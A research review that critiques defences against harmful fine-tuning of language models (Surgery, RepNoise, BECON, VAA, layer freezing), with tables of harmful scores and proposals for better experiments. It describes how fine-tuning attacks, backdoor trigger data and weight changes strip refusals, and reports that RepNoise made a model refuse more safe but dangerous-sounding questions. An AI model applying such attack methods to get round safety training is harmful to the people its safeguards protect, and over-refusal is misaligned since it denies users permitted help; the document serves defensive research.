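The claim that early layers are the hardest to keep from learning harm rests on one experiment. Liu and colleagues trained models with their defence, Surgery, which penalises a particular pattern of attention, and then measured that pattern in each layer. The defence greatly reduced harmful answers, but the measurements are much weaker evidence for the claim about early layers, because a layer can have a high reading for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to protect.

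### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its meaning warrants. It is usually the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink in Transformers* that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token gets the largest share of attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that a head has to divide a fixed total of attention even when no token is relevant, so the surplus goes to a token that carries little information.

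Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, offer a reason why the sink tends to be the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens average over everything before them, which evens out their vectors. This makes the first token's vector unusual, and a feed-forward block in one of the first layers amplifies the difference. When the team stopped another token in Llama 2 7B from attending to anything before it, that token became a sink too.

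According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), attention sinks store extra attention without contributing to the head's output. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the sink is therefore close to idle. The paper also reports that sinks appear during the original training on text, so safety training does not create them.

### How Surgery works

Liu and colleagues define the sink token as the one that receives the most attention from the other tokens, added up over all heads. A head's sink value is the average share of attention that the other tokens give to it:

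α = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ

N is the number of other tokens, and Aᵢ is the share of token i's attention that goes to the sink. The sink value lies between 0 and 1 and varies widely. In Llama 3 8B, for example, it is high for the first head of the last layer and low for the first head of the first layer.

The team then compared each head's sink value on two sets of text. Both consist of harmful requests, but one set has harmful answers and the other has refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

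d = α(harmful answers) − α(refusals)

Surgery adds a penalty for positive divergence to the loss during the customer's fine-tuning run:

f(w) + λ (1/H) Σₕ ReLU(dₕ)

Here f(w) is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, H is the number of heads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a head has a sink value of 0.7 on harmful answers and 0.5 on refusals, d is 0.2. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, and Liu and colleagues usually set λ to 300, so this head would add 300 × 0.2 / 1,024, or about 0.06, to the loss. If the two sink values were swapped, the head would add nothing.

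At each training step, the provider draws a batch of the customer's data, a batch of harmful answers and a batch of refusals. It computes f(w) on the first batch and the divergences on the other two. The provider needs its own harmful examples and refusals, but it doesn't need to identify which of the customer's examples are harmful. Surgery doesn't train the model to write the refusals, because only the attention on them enters the loss.

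In the example, training could remove the penalty either by lowering the sink value on harmful answers from 0.7 to 0.5 or by raising the sink value on refusals from 0.5 to 0.7. The second change would not affect how the head processes harmful answers.

### How well it works

In the standard test, the customer's data contained 900 school maths problems and 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the harmful score (%) after fine-tuning. The best rival defence was Lisa for Llama and SafeGrad for Gemma, while Lisa and AsFT tied for Qwen. All three are also applied during the customer's fine-tuning run.

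| Model | No defence | Best rival defence | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 | 17.2 | 11.3 |

The defence did not lower Llama's accuracy on the maths problems, which was 68.5%, compared with 64.7% without a defence. It lengthened the run only from 11 minutes to about 14. The harmful score fell by similar amounts on two other sets of harmful requests.

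A weak penalty was enough for most of this effect in Llama, where the harmful score was 10.7% with λ at 10 instead of 300. Making the penalty stronger can increase the harmful score. In Qwen, it rose from 11.3% back up to 22.2% when λ was raised from 300 to 500.

Surgery also lowered Llama's harmful score when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, from 15.1% without a defence to 5.5%. This 9.6-point reduction is about half the 18.7-point reduction in the standard test. Training on harmless data can weaken refusal, so some of the benefit may come from preventing that. But the penalty may also make the model more likely to refuse than it was before fine-tuning. In a run with a tenth of the usual learning rate, which should change the model much less, the harmful score was 14.8% without a defence and 1.5% with Surgery. A low harmful score therefore does not show how much harmful learning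 the penalty prevented.

### Do the penalised heads learn harm?

Before training with Surgery, about half the heads had positive divergence and the other half had negative divergence. In a plain-language summary, Liu and colleagues call the two groups "harmful-associated" and "safe-associated". They support these labels with two experiments.

One experiment varied the share of harmful examples in the customer's data and counted the heads with positive divergence after training. Lisa, one of the defences tested, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safe answers. Under Lisa, the count rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share rose from 0 to 0.5. Separately, Lisa's harmful score rose from 14.8% to 20.1% as the harmful share rose from 0.1 to 0.4.

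Liu and colleagues take the joint rise as a sign of a causal connection, but harmful data could raise both numbers without either affecting the other. The change is also small, at 27 heads out of 1,024. More than half of the heads were already positive after training on clean data, when the model gave harmful answers to only 11.3% of the test prompts. If positive heads are the ones that learn harm, it is odd that a model with no harmful examples to learn from has so many.

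The other experiment switched heads off by setting their output to zero. As an intervention, this would be better evidence, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. Disabling positive heads reduces harmfulness according to the heading and the figure caption. According to the text under the heading, disabling them increases harmfulness and disabling negative heads reduces it. The conclusion in the next sentence fits the heading again: positive heads contribute most to harmful behaviour. Most likely, someone swapped the two groups in one sentence, since everything else in the paper fits the heading.

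Even on that reading, the role of these heads is unclear. If attention to the sink contributes almost nothing to a head's output, a head with positive divergence is less active on harmful answers than on refusals. Surgery would then make such heads attend more to the harmful text or less to the refusals. This could still protect the model, perhaps because some heads carry a warning from the request to the answer and harmful fine-tuning succeeds partly by leaving them inactive. But in that case positive divergence would mark a loss of safe behaviour, and describing the heads as storing or learning harm would be misleading.

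A comparison in the paper's appendix raises further doubt about whether sink divergence identifies the right heads. Liu and colleagues devised a second measure, harmful divergence, which replaces the sink value with the length of the head's activation vector. It also divides the heads into two roughly equal groups, but the two measures put 508 of Llama's 1,024 heads in opposite groups, about as many as would be expected by chance.

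Yet penalising harmful divergence worked nearly as well as Surgery. At the best setting of λ, it lowered Llama's harmful score to 9.4%, compared with 8.9% for Surgery, and Gemma's to 11.6%, compared with 8.2%. Surgery's success is therefore poor evidence that positive sink divergence identifies the heads that learn harm. Penalising almost any difference between harmful answers and refusals might have a similar effect.

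Results from Gemma suggest that strong sinks may not be necessary either. *House of Cards* (2024) found no attention sinks in the first eight layers of Gemma 2 when it averaged over heads, and Liu and colleagues found that Gemma's sink values were relatively small. They attribute Surgery's success across models to how common sinks are, but Surgery reduced Gemma's harmful score about as much as Llama's.

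### From the layer-by-layer plot to the claim

Liu and colleagues compared layers by adding up the sink divergence of all the heads in each layer, before and after training with Surgery, in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. In both models, the sums became negative across the layers. The team based its claim about suppression on the larger values it observed in the earlier layers.

The paper does not specify whether the values were larger before training, after it, or both. The remark comes right after a description of the values after training, so it probably refers to those. Another passage supports this reading by listing as a limitation that a few heads in the early layers did not become negative. If the remark referred only to the values before training, it would not be evidence about suppression.

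On the likelier reading, the argument needs four premises:

1. After training, sink divergence was higher in the earlier layers.
2. A higher final value means that the penalty achieved less.
3. The penalty pushed equally hard on every layer.
4. Sink divergence measures harmful learning equally well at every depth.

We can accept that the final values were higher in the earlier layers, but the other premises are all doubtful. The objections below are mostly inferences from Surgery's formula and general research on attention sinks, and are not published criticisms of the method.

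A higher final value doesn't necessarily mean less suppression. Suppose the sum for an early layer falls from 2 to −0.5, while the sum for a late layer falls from −1 to −2. The early layer ends higher, but its sum fell by 2.5 and the late layer's by only 1. To compare how well the penalty worked, we also need each layer's starting value.

Values below zero are especially hard to interpret because ReLU removes the penalty once a head's divergence reaches zero. Heads at −0.01 and −0.3 both incur no penalty. If all 32 heads in an early layer are at −0.01, the sum is −0.32. If a late layer has 31 heads at −0.1 and one at 0.3, the sum is −2.8. The late layer looks better protected, but it contains the only head that still incurs a penalty.

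A head's divergence may end up well below zero for incidental reasons. Surgery calculates divergence on small batches, so a head that averages −0.02 may be positive on some batches, and the penalty pushes it further down each time. Heads whose divergence varies more from batch to batch should therefore finish lower. Changes made for one head can also affect others, because all later layers receive its output.

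**The range of possible divergences differs by layer.** A sink value cannot be negative, so a head's divergence cannot fall below the negative of its sink value on refusals. If a head gives the sink 5% of its attention on refusals, its divergence can fall only to −0.05, while at 80% it can fall to −0.8. Summed over a layer of 32 identical heads, the lowest possible values are −1.6 at 5% and −25.6 at 80%.

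Attention sinks are weak in the first layers of several models. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that attention to the first token in Llama 2 7B was low in the earliest layers and jumped at around layer 2. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that the first two layers spread attention more evenly and that sinks often appear in the intermediate ones. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that layers 0 to 3 of Pythia 1B, a small research model, never developed a sink during training. The sum would stay near zero in such layers however well the penalty worked.

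This can explain high values in the first few layers, but probably not across the whole first third of a network. In Llama 2 7B, for instance, the sink is already strong by about layer 3. Whether this explanation is enough depends on how far the high values extend, which Liu and colleagues do not say in the text.

**The penalty affects some heads more strongly than others.** Every head with positive divergence counts equally in the loss, but training changes attention indirectly. The model's weights determine a score for each token, and the softmax function converts these scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. If a token's share is α, a small change in its score changes the share by α(1 − α) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when α is 0.5, but only about 0.05 when α is 0.05. Heads whose sink values are very low or close to 1 therefore respond weakly to the penalty.

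Training also has fewer ways to change attention in early layers, because it can change a head's attention only through that head's layer and the ones before it. In layer 0, attention depends only on the token vectors, token positions and the head's own weights. This could make early layers harder to suppress with Surgery's penalty. But the difficulty would come from how attention works in a stack of layers, so we would expect it with harmless text too.

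Sink divergence may mean different things at different depths, because in the first layers it may partly measure the length of the answers. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the second token gives half of its attention to the first token and the third gives a third, so the first token's average share falls as the text gets longer. That average is about 0.071 for a text of 50 tokens and 0.042 for one of 100. The difference in length alone would therefore give this head a divergence of −0.029 if the refusals were 50 tokens long and the harmful answers 100, or 0.029 if the lengths were reversed.

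Training against a measure can also make it less informative. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested, on Llama 2 7B, an attention score meant to show whether a model uses the examples in its prompt. Training with a penalty that rewarded a high score brought it within 0.5% of its maximum, but the model's measured ability to learn from those examples remained near zero. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 37.1% to 27.9%. The paper concludes that such scores are useful for studying models that have not been trained to improve them. Its evidence comes from one model and mostly from single runs, but the warning applies to Surgery, which trains a model to lower sink divergence and then uses the same measure to judge what each layer has learned.

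Liu and colleagues measured behaviour separately with the harmful score, which shows that the defence works for the model as a whole. They have no such measure for individual layers. They always applied the penalty to every head, so none of their runs shows what happens when it applies only to the early layers or only to the late ones.

The best evidence for the paper's claim is the small group of early heads that stayed positive and so still incurred the penalty at the end of training. In Llama, 30 of the 1,024 heads stayed positive, though the paper does not report how many of them were in early layers. Even if all 30 were in the first eight layers, the penalty would have worked on 88% of the 256 heads there. So a few early heads seem to resist Surgery's penalty, but this does not show that early layers as a whole keep learning harm.

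### A direct test

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with five values of λ between 0.1 and 500. A simple first step would be to use similar models and plot, for each value, how much of every layer's original positive divergence remains, leaving out negative heads. If early layers are harder to suppress, removing the same fraction should take a larger λ there than in late layers.

A fuller test would penalise a quarter of the layers at a time (0 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 23 and 24 to 31), with several runs for each group. Each group in Llama 3 8B has 256 heads, so the penalty per head would be easy to keep equal. The experimenters would record how large λ has to be to remove, say, 90% of the positive divergence in each group, and how far accuracy on the customer's task falls as a result. They should use harmful answers and refusals of the same length.

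Researchers would also need a comparison without harmful text. They could replace the harmful answers and refusals with formal and casual answers to harmless questions, and train the heads to reduce the difference in sink value between the formal and casual answers. If layers 0 to 7 again needed the largest λ, the difficulty would not be specific to harm.

Finally, they would need a measure of harmful learning that does not involve attention sinks. After a normal run with Surgery, they could restore the original weights in one group of layers at a time and measure the harmful score, checking that the answers were still coherent. If the early layers had learned the most harm despite the penalty, restoring them should lower the score the most. If layers 0 to 7 needed the largest λ but restoring them barely changed the score, the early layers would be hard to change with this penalty but would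 not contain most of the remaining harmful learning.

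## Why a penalty on harmful output can leave the early layers intact

A defence that penalises harmful answers may leave the early layers unchanged because the last few layers can satisfy the penalty on their own. The hidden states that reach the last layers can then stay the same, and an attacker who retrains the model only has to reconnect those states to the output.

Rosati and colleagues used this idea to explain why simpler defences fail, and based their own defence, RepNoise, on it. The idea applies only partly to Surgery, which penalises attention in every layer rather than the model's output.

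### Information that the output hides

The argument relies on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Here X is a harmful text and Z is the hidden state it produces. H(X) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which text X is, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known.

Suppose X is one of eight equally likely sets of instructions for a burglary, so H(X) is 3 bits. If layer 10 produces a different hidden state Z for each set, then Z identifies the set, and I(X; Z) is also 3 bits. If the last layers then turn all eight into the same refusal, the output carries no information about which set the model received. The model can still tell the instructions apart at layer 10, but we can't see this from the output alone.

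This is consistent with a general rule, the data processing inequality:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

The model computes its output Y from its hidden states Z. This computation can lose information about the text but cannot add any, so Y never carries more information about the text than Z does. Y can carry much less, so a penalty that reduces the information in Y may leave the information in Z unchanged. Rosati and colleagues therefore aim to reduce the information in Z.

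They state the problem slightly differently, saying that hidden states can contain little information about harmful output and still contain a lot about the input. Strictly speaking, a hidden state that preserves the whole input also preserves everything that can be inferred from the input about the output. The statement makes sense if "information" about harmful output means how well the model's later layers currently predict that output from the hidden state, which is what a penalty on the output changes.

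The paper also offers a proof that lowering I(X; Z) for harmful text makes fine-tuning least likely to produce a harmful model. The proof sets several terms to zero for simplicity. It also assumes that lowering the right side of the inequality always lowers the left side, which is certain only once the right side drops below the left side's old value. The proof is therefore better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

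### The three parts of RepNoise's loss

RepNoise is a form of immunisation, so the developer applies it before releasing the model. It minimises

L = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

where α and β set the balance between the terms.

The stability term is the ordinary loss on safe answers, and it keeps the model useful. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers with a minus sign, so training increases that loss and makes harmful answers less likely. Rosati and colleagues call these two terms together the adversarial loss, and changing only the last layers could be enough to lower it. The noise term measures how much the hidden states for harmful answers differ from random noise. If those states had exactly the same distribution as noise whatever the text, they would carry no information about the text.

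To reach the earlier layers, the method applies the penalties at every layer. In each one, it takes the vector that the feed-forward block is about to add to the residual stream and compares it with noise. It also passes each layer's vector directly to the model's output matrix, as if the network ended there, and raises the loss on the harmful answer.

The training data pairs each harmful question with a harmful answer and a safe one. The penalties skip the question's tokens, because the model has to understand the question to refuse it.

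Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama 2 7B Chat. Their harmfulness score is the average probability, from 0 to 1, that a classifier assigns to an answer being harmful. After the weakest of the main attacks, the score was 0.47 without a defence, 0.26 with the adversarial loss alone and 0.08 with RepNoise. After the strongest, the corresponding scores were 0.73, 0.77 and 0.12. The adversarial loss alone therefore protected the model somewhat against the weakest attack but not against the strongest.

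The team also removed parts of RepNoise to see which ones mattered. Raising the loss on harmful answers only at the end of the network, instead of at every layer, gave a score of 0.44 after the weakest attack, almost as high as without a defence. This result is the most direct support for the idea that a penalty on the output is too easy to satisfy. Removing the noise term did not change the score after the weakest attack, but raised the score after the strongest from 0.12 to 0.71.

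### Where the two defences change the model

Rosati and colleagues compared each layer's weights in a defended model with those in an undefended model that an attack had made harmful. The difference was largest in the last layers when the defense used the adversarial loss, and was spread more evenly when it used RepNoise. Fine-tuning on harmless data also often changes the late layers most, so the larger change there may not be specific to penalties on harmful output.

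Passing the hidden states from each layer through the output matrix gives an estimate of the probability the model assigns to harmful text at that depth. With the adversarial loss, this probability dropped mainly towards the last layer, while RepNoise lowered it at nearly every depth. The RepNoise result is unsurprising, because its training directly lowers almost the same quantity. The adversarial result is more informative, because that loss does not specify which layers should change, and training mostly changed the late ones.

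After a successful attack on the model trained with the adversarial loss, a two-dimensional plot of its last-layer hidden states looked much like the original model's. We would expect this if the attack had reconnected features that the defence had left in place. But the evidence is weak, because a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in vectors with thousands of numbers.

Probes do not clearly support the claim that RepNoise works by removing information. In the version that gave the best protection, harm probes were on average only 0.003 less accurate than in the original model, which could be due to chance. A differently weighted version reduced probe accuracy more, but a model with that weighting scored 0.65 after a strong attack that the best version withstood. Still, RepNoise may have removed information that harm probes do not detect.

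### The freezing experiment

To test whether the defence needs to change the early layers, Rosati and colleagues trained several models with it, freezing different layers in each. They then attacked each model with no layers frozen. The table gives the harmfulness score after three attacks.

| Layers frozen while training the defence | Weakest attack | Attack with more data | Attack with larger training steps |
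|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None (full defence) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output matrix only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Freezing layers 0 to 10 removed the protection entirely, while freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. After the weakest attack, the model with layers 0 to 10 frozen was more harmful than one with no defence (0.73 compared with 0.47).

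The results for the middle layers depend on the attack. After the weakest attack, freezing layers 10 to 20 raised the score only from 0.08 to 0.13, which suggests that the defence hardly depends on changes to those layers. After the two stronger attacks, the scores with the same layers frozen were 0.55 and 0.56, so most of the protection was gone. Changes in the first layers can stop a weak attack only if the later layers can change too, and stopping a stronger attack also requires changes in the middle layers.

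One result looks wrong, because freezing only the last layer gave 0.67 after the attack with more data, while freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last layer, gave 0.13. Chance is a likely explanation, since RepNoise is very sensitive to the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples. For a different strong attack, three seeds gave scores of 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77. In the attack with larger training steps, however, all three seeds gave between 0.09 and 0.12, so the seed alone is unlikely to explain the scores of 0.56 and 0.72 in that attack's column.

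The experiment is good evidence that this particular defence has to change the early layers, but it does not show that those layers store harmful knowledge. As with unlearning, changing an early layer could block access to facts stored in later layers, and a harmfulness score does not measure whether the answers are accurate.

The comparison between early and late layers is also uneven. When layers 20 to 31 are frozen, training can still change the vectors they add by changing the earlier layers, which supply their input. But no later layer can change the vectors that layers 0 to 10 produce, so when those are frozen, the noise penalty has almost no effect on them and the defence loses about a third of the layers it targets. We would expect the same imbalance if RepNoise were used to stop a model from learning something harmless, such as French.

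The table is also evidence that early layers can be changed in the way a defender wants, since RepNoise changed them and withstood these three attacks. How well a defence suppresses harmful learning in early layers may depend largely on whether its penalty acts on them directly.

### Features that harmless skills also need

A penalty might also spare the early layers because harmless skills depend on the same features. For example, the superficial patterns that Geva and colleagues found in early feed-forward blocks are useful for every kind of text. Destroying these patterns to block harmful answers should make the model worse at everything.

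RepNoise changed the early layers with little damage to the model's general abilities. The MMLU score fell from 46% to 45%, and no other benchmark score fell by more than two percentage points. The defended model was also as good as the original at learning new harmless tasks, such as turning restaurant descriptions into structured data.

The defense hurt performance more on safe questions that sound dangerous. The original model fully answered 88% of a set of such questions, and the defended model 71%. Most of the difference came from answers that partly helped and partly refused. This drop would probably not show up on a benchmark like MMLU, because few of its questions sound like requests for something dangerous.

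A similar conflict arose within the training data when the team applied the penalties to the tokens of the question as well as the answer. The harmfulness score then ranged from 0.00 to 0.74 across attacks. The team attributes this to contradictory gradients, since the stability term and the penalties now acted on the same representation of the question. Harmful and safe behaviour clearly needed the same information here, though this problem is not specific to early layers.

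*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tests VAA, a defence that reduces general ability much more. VAA trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, with extra emphasis on the examples on which it does worst. It kept Zephyr 7B's harmfulness very low throughout a long attack, but before the attack the defended model averaged only 42.5% accuracy on four general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. The low harmfulness may partly reflect this loss of ability, because the judge rated how useful each answer was for the harmful request.

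These results suggest that strong protection can reduce a model's harmless skills, but they don't show that protecting the early layers causes the loss. To test this, researchers could apply the noise penalty to one group of layers at a time, adjust its strength until harmfulness after an attack falls by the same amount for each group, and compare the loss of harmless skills. If early features are shared more widely, protecting the early layers should cause a greater loss.

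### Whether other layers compensate

A defence could also change the early layers and still fail because other layers make up for the change. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a later layer may supply a signal that an earlier one no longer provides.

The freezing experiment shows something like this during training of the defence. With layers 20 to 31 frozen, changes in the other layers provided nearly all the usual protection. But the later two thirds of the network could not make up for freezing layers 0 to 10.

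For attacks, the evidence is less direct. Rosati and colleagues examined a RepNoise model after an attack strong enough to defeat the defence. The model assigned harmful text about the same probability as an attacked model without a defence did, but a plot of its last-layer hidden states looked quite different, with harmful and harmless texts largely collapsed onto a single shape. The attack may therefore have found a new way to produce harmful answers instead of restoring the old one, but the plot cannot show which layers were responsible. Lee and colleagues' successful attacks with the early and middle layers frozen are stronger evidence that later layers can compensate.

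### Content that pretraining has already supplied

The early layers may not need to learn anything during an attack, because fine-tuning may only have to redirect what the model already knows into its answers. Rosati and colleagues, who favour this view, also applied RepNoise to the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training. The defence suppressed the model's harmful answers, lowering its harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08, but did not make them hard to recover. Later attacks raised the score again, in several cases to between 0.63 and 0.73.

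However, a harmfulness score cannot prove that the model reused old knowledge. Rosati and colleagues also attacked a network with random weights, which contains no knowledge. After the weakest attack it scored 0.46, almost the same as the chat model's 0.47, and with more data it scored above 0.8. It had learned to imitate harmful text closely enough that the classifier labelled its output harmful. A test of reuse therefore has to measure whether the answers are accurate.

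In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) report such a test. They trained Zephyr 7B to unlearn hazardous biology, after which its accuracy on four-option questions was 26%, about the same as guessing. After further training on only 60 samples of the unlearned material, it reached 63%. Li, Pan and colleagues had measured 65.5% for the same model before unlearning. Sixty samples are unlikely to contain the answers to most of a large test, so much of the knowledge must have survived.

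When the team combined unlearning with their own immunisation method, BECON, the same retraining raised accuracy only to 36%. This could mean that less of the knowledge remained or that it took longer to recover. Retraining for much longer would help show which.

Reuse is the best supported of the three explanations, and it changes how we should interpret signs of harm in early layers after a defended training run. If the features were there before the run, the defence failed to remove features from the model's original training, rather than failing to block new harmful learning. Removing existing features is a different and probably harder task. Measuring the same features before the run would help to show whether they were already there or were learned during it.

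### How well immunisation lasts

RepNoise's protection was narrow even in the original paper. A stronger attack than those in the main experiments raised the harmfulness score to 0.74. The defence still worked against attacks that used whole categories of harm, such as violence or privacy, left out of its training data, but all of these categories came from the same dataset, BeaverTails. When the attack used a different collection of harmful questions, the score reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 for a similar attack with BeaverTails. Adding some examples from the new collection to the defence's training data lowered the score to 0.01.

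RepNoise does not seem to remove harmful information in general. If it had removed what a model needs to answer harmful questions, a new set of similar questions should not have brought the answers back so easily. Although the defence changed the early layers, it seems to have depended on features of the text it was trained on.

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences and found that each relies on a limited model of the attacker, such as a short simulated attack or small changes to the weights. An attacker can exceed those limits once the weights are public. They tested six of the defences on four models at three attack strengths, and measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 as training continued.

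In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at its release, by an average of 0.37. In most runs, its harmfulness began to rise after about as much training as the undefended model's did. The defences made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B under the strongest attack: the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

Other results varied more. With VAA, Zephyr's harmfulness score never rose above 0.069. Qwen3 8B with the same defence ended at 0.241 after the strongest attack, but its accuracy on general tests fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, so the attacker obtained a more harmful but much less capable model. The team ran each combination only once and did not test RepNoise or any other defence that works mainly by removing harmful information. They cite an earlier evaluation of RepNoise by Qi and colleagues, in which changing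 details such as the random seed or the data overturned the original conclusions.

Nguyen and colleagues retested RepNoise, together with BECON and TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmful data for increasing lengths of time. The table gives the harmful score (%).

| Defence | Shortest attack | Medium attack | Long attack | Longest attack |
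|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

The defences differ greatly after a short attack, but the difference almost disappears after the longest one. RepNoise does better than BECON in the medium attack. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

BECON builds on earlier attempts to slow harmful training by shaping the loss like a narrow valley, where steps small enough not to overshoot the steep sides make little progress along the floor. The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the strongest curvature to the weakest. Under simplifying assumptions, the distance between the weights after t steps, θₜ, and the best weights for the harmful task, θ\*, satisfies

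‖θₜ − θ\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖²

When κ is large, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the right side shrinks slowly. But the right side is only an upper limit, so training can be much faster than it suggests.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also try to place the released model on a plateau, where the gradient on harmful examples is small and each training step has little effect. To do this, BECON simulates one harmful training step and penalises any fall in the harmful loss. In a test with some harmful examples mixed into ordinary customer data, the harmful score was 23.9% without immunisation. Raising only the condition number reduced it to 20.1%, adding only the plateau reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both reduced it to 3.7%. Aiming for small gradients conflicts with part of the theory behind RepNoise, in which larger gradients on harmful text make a harmful model harder to reach.

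A plateau can form with little change to the early layers. If a few late layers respond weakly to their input, the gradient becomes small in all the layers before them, whatever those layers contain. This is an inference from how gradients travel, not a finding of the paper. If it is right, changing the late layers is another way to satisfy a penalty while leaving earlier features usable.

BECON also lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%, though the MMLU score barely changed. This kind of defence may also be limited in what it can achieve. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents a proof that an attacker who adapts to the defence can efficiently undo any protection that works by slowing convergence.

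Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found similar weaknesses in models that generate or classify images. They tested four immunisation methods, some of which aim to stop a model from learning to imitate an artist's style. They varied the attacker's data, the training procedure and the starting weights, and each change substantially weakened the protection. In some cases, the immunised model learned the style better than the original did.

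One change rescaled the released weights without changing the model's output at all. Immunisation normally reduced the similarity between the model's images and one artist's style by 18%, but by only 5% after the rescaling. If the method had removed what the model needs to imitate the style, the rescaling should have made little difference. The protection must have depended partly on how the weights represented the model's calculation, not only on what the model could compute.

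The team also found that one method's protection depended largely on the artist's name. Its changes to the weights amplified the signal for the protected name by a factor of 58 to 111, compared with 11 to 15 for other artists' names, and the protection weakened when the training captions described the style without naming anyone. Training had lowered the penalty without removing the underlying ability, as it does when a language model learns to lower the score of "Sure". Image generators are built differently from language models, so these results do not show which layers of a language model would keep that ability.

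## Whether freezing the located layers protects a model

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can freeze the layers that refusal depends on, which is simpler than immunisation. If harmful fine-tuning removes refusal by changing those layers, freezing them should preserve it. Freezing has worked well in several models when the training data contained little or nothing harmful, but it did not preserve refusal in any of the six models that Lee and colleagues trained on 100 harmful examples.

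### Fine-tuning around the safety layers

Li and colleagues froze the safety layers they had located, such as layers 6 to 12 of Llama 3 8B, and fine-tuned the rest. They call this safely partial-parameter fine-tuning, or SPPFT.

Freezing layers 6 to 12 fixes their weights, but their outputs can still change. Training can change layers 0 to 5, so layer 6 may receive different hidden states than before. Training can also change layers 13 to 31, which may then process the frozen layers' outputs differently.

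Most of Li and colleagues' tests used data with no harmful content. One dataset contained ordinary questions and answers. In another, every answer opened with agreement, such as "Sure", which can weaken a model's refusals even when the questions are harmless. A third mixed ordinary examples with backdoor examples, so that answers opened with agreement only when the request contained a trigger phrase.

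After training, the team gave each of their four models 520 harmful questions and measured the share it was willing to answer. With nothing frozen, this share rose by an average of 26 percentage points after training on the ordinary data and by about 58 points after each of the other two datasets. With the safety layers frozen, it rose by only 3 to 4 points after any of the three datasets. Freezing had little effect on how well the models learned the customer's task.

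The effect of freezing depended on which layers were frozen. After training on the agreeable answers, Llama 3 8B was willing to answer 43% of the harmful questions with nothing frozen and 6% with layers 6 to 12 frozen. Freezing layers 13 to 31 only lowered the figure to 34%, though that is 19 layers rather than seven, and freezing layers 0 to 5 raised it to 66%. So the benefit did not come simply from training fewer weights.

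Lee and colleagues mention only the backdoor and ordinary data in describing these tests, but Li and colleagues also added harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that two of the models then answered.

| Harmful examples added | Llama 2 7B Chat, nothing frozen | Llama 2 7B Chat, safety layers frozen | Phi-3 mini, nothing frozen | Phi-3 mini, safety layers frozen |
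|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0 | 7.9 | 59.4 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 53.7 | 25.6 | 90.7 | 23.3 |
| 200 | 93.5 | 68.3 | 98.8 | 78.8 |

Freezing did better than Lisa, another defence, in all six comparisons. But its protection weakened quickly as the share of harmful examples rose, and with 200 harmful examples both models answered more than two thirds of the questions.

### Training on harmful examples alone

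Lee and colleagues ran a harder test without the ordinary data. They trained six models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, keeping every layer frozen from the input up to the transition depth, where copying in a healthy hidden state begins to restore refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, they froze the first 18 of 32 layers (0 to 17).

They ran each test three times, with different random seeds and different samples of training examples. For comparison, they also froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. If freezing that many layers anywhere weakens the training, this control should also protect the model.

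Before the training, the models refused 91 to 100% of the harmful prompts. The next table gives the results after it, as ranges over the three runs. "Unsafe" is the percentage of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals, nothing frozen | Refusals, located layers frozen | Refusals, control | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, control |
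|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–17 | 0 | 0–1 | 0 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0–15 | 1–6 | 0–3 | 1–4 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0–16 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 6–7 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0–20 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
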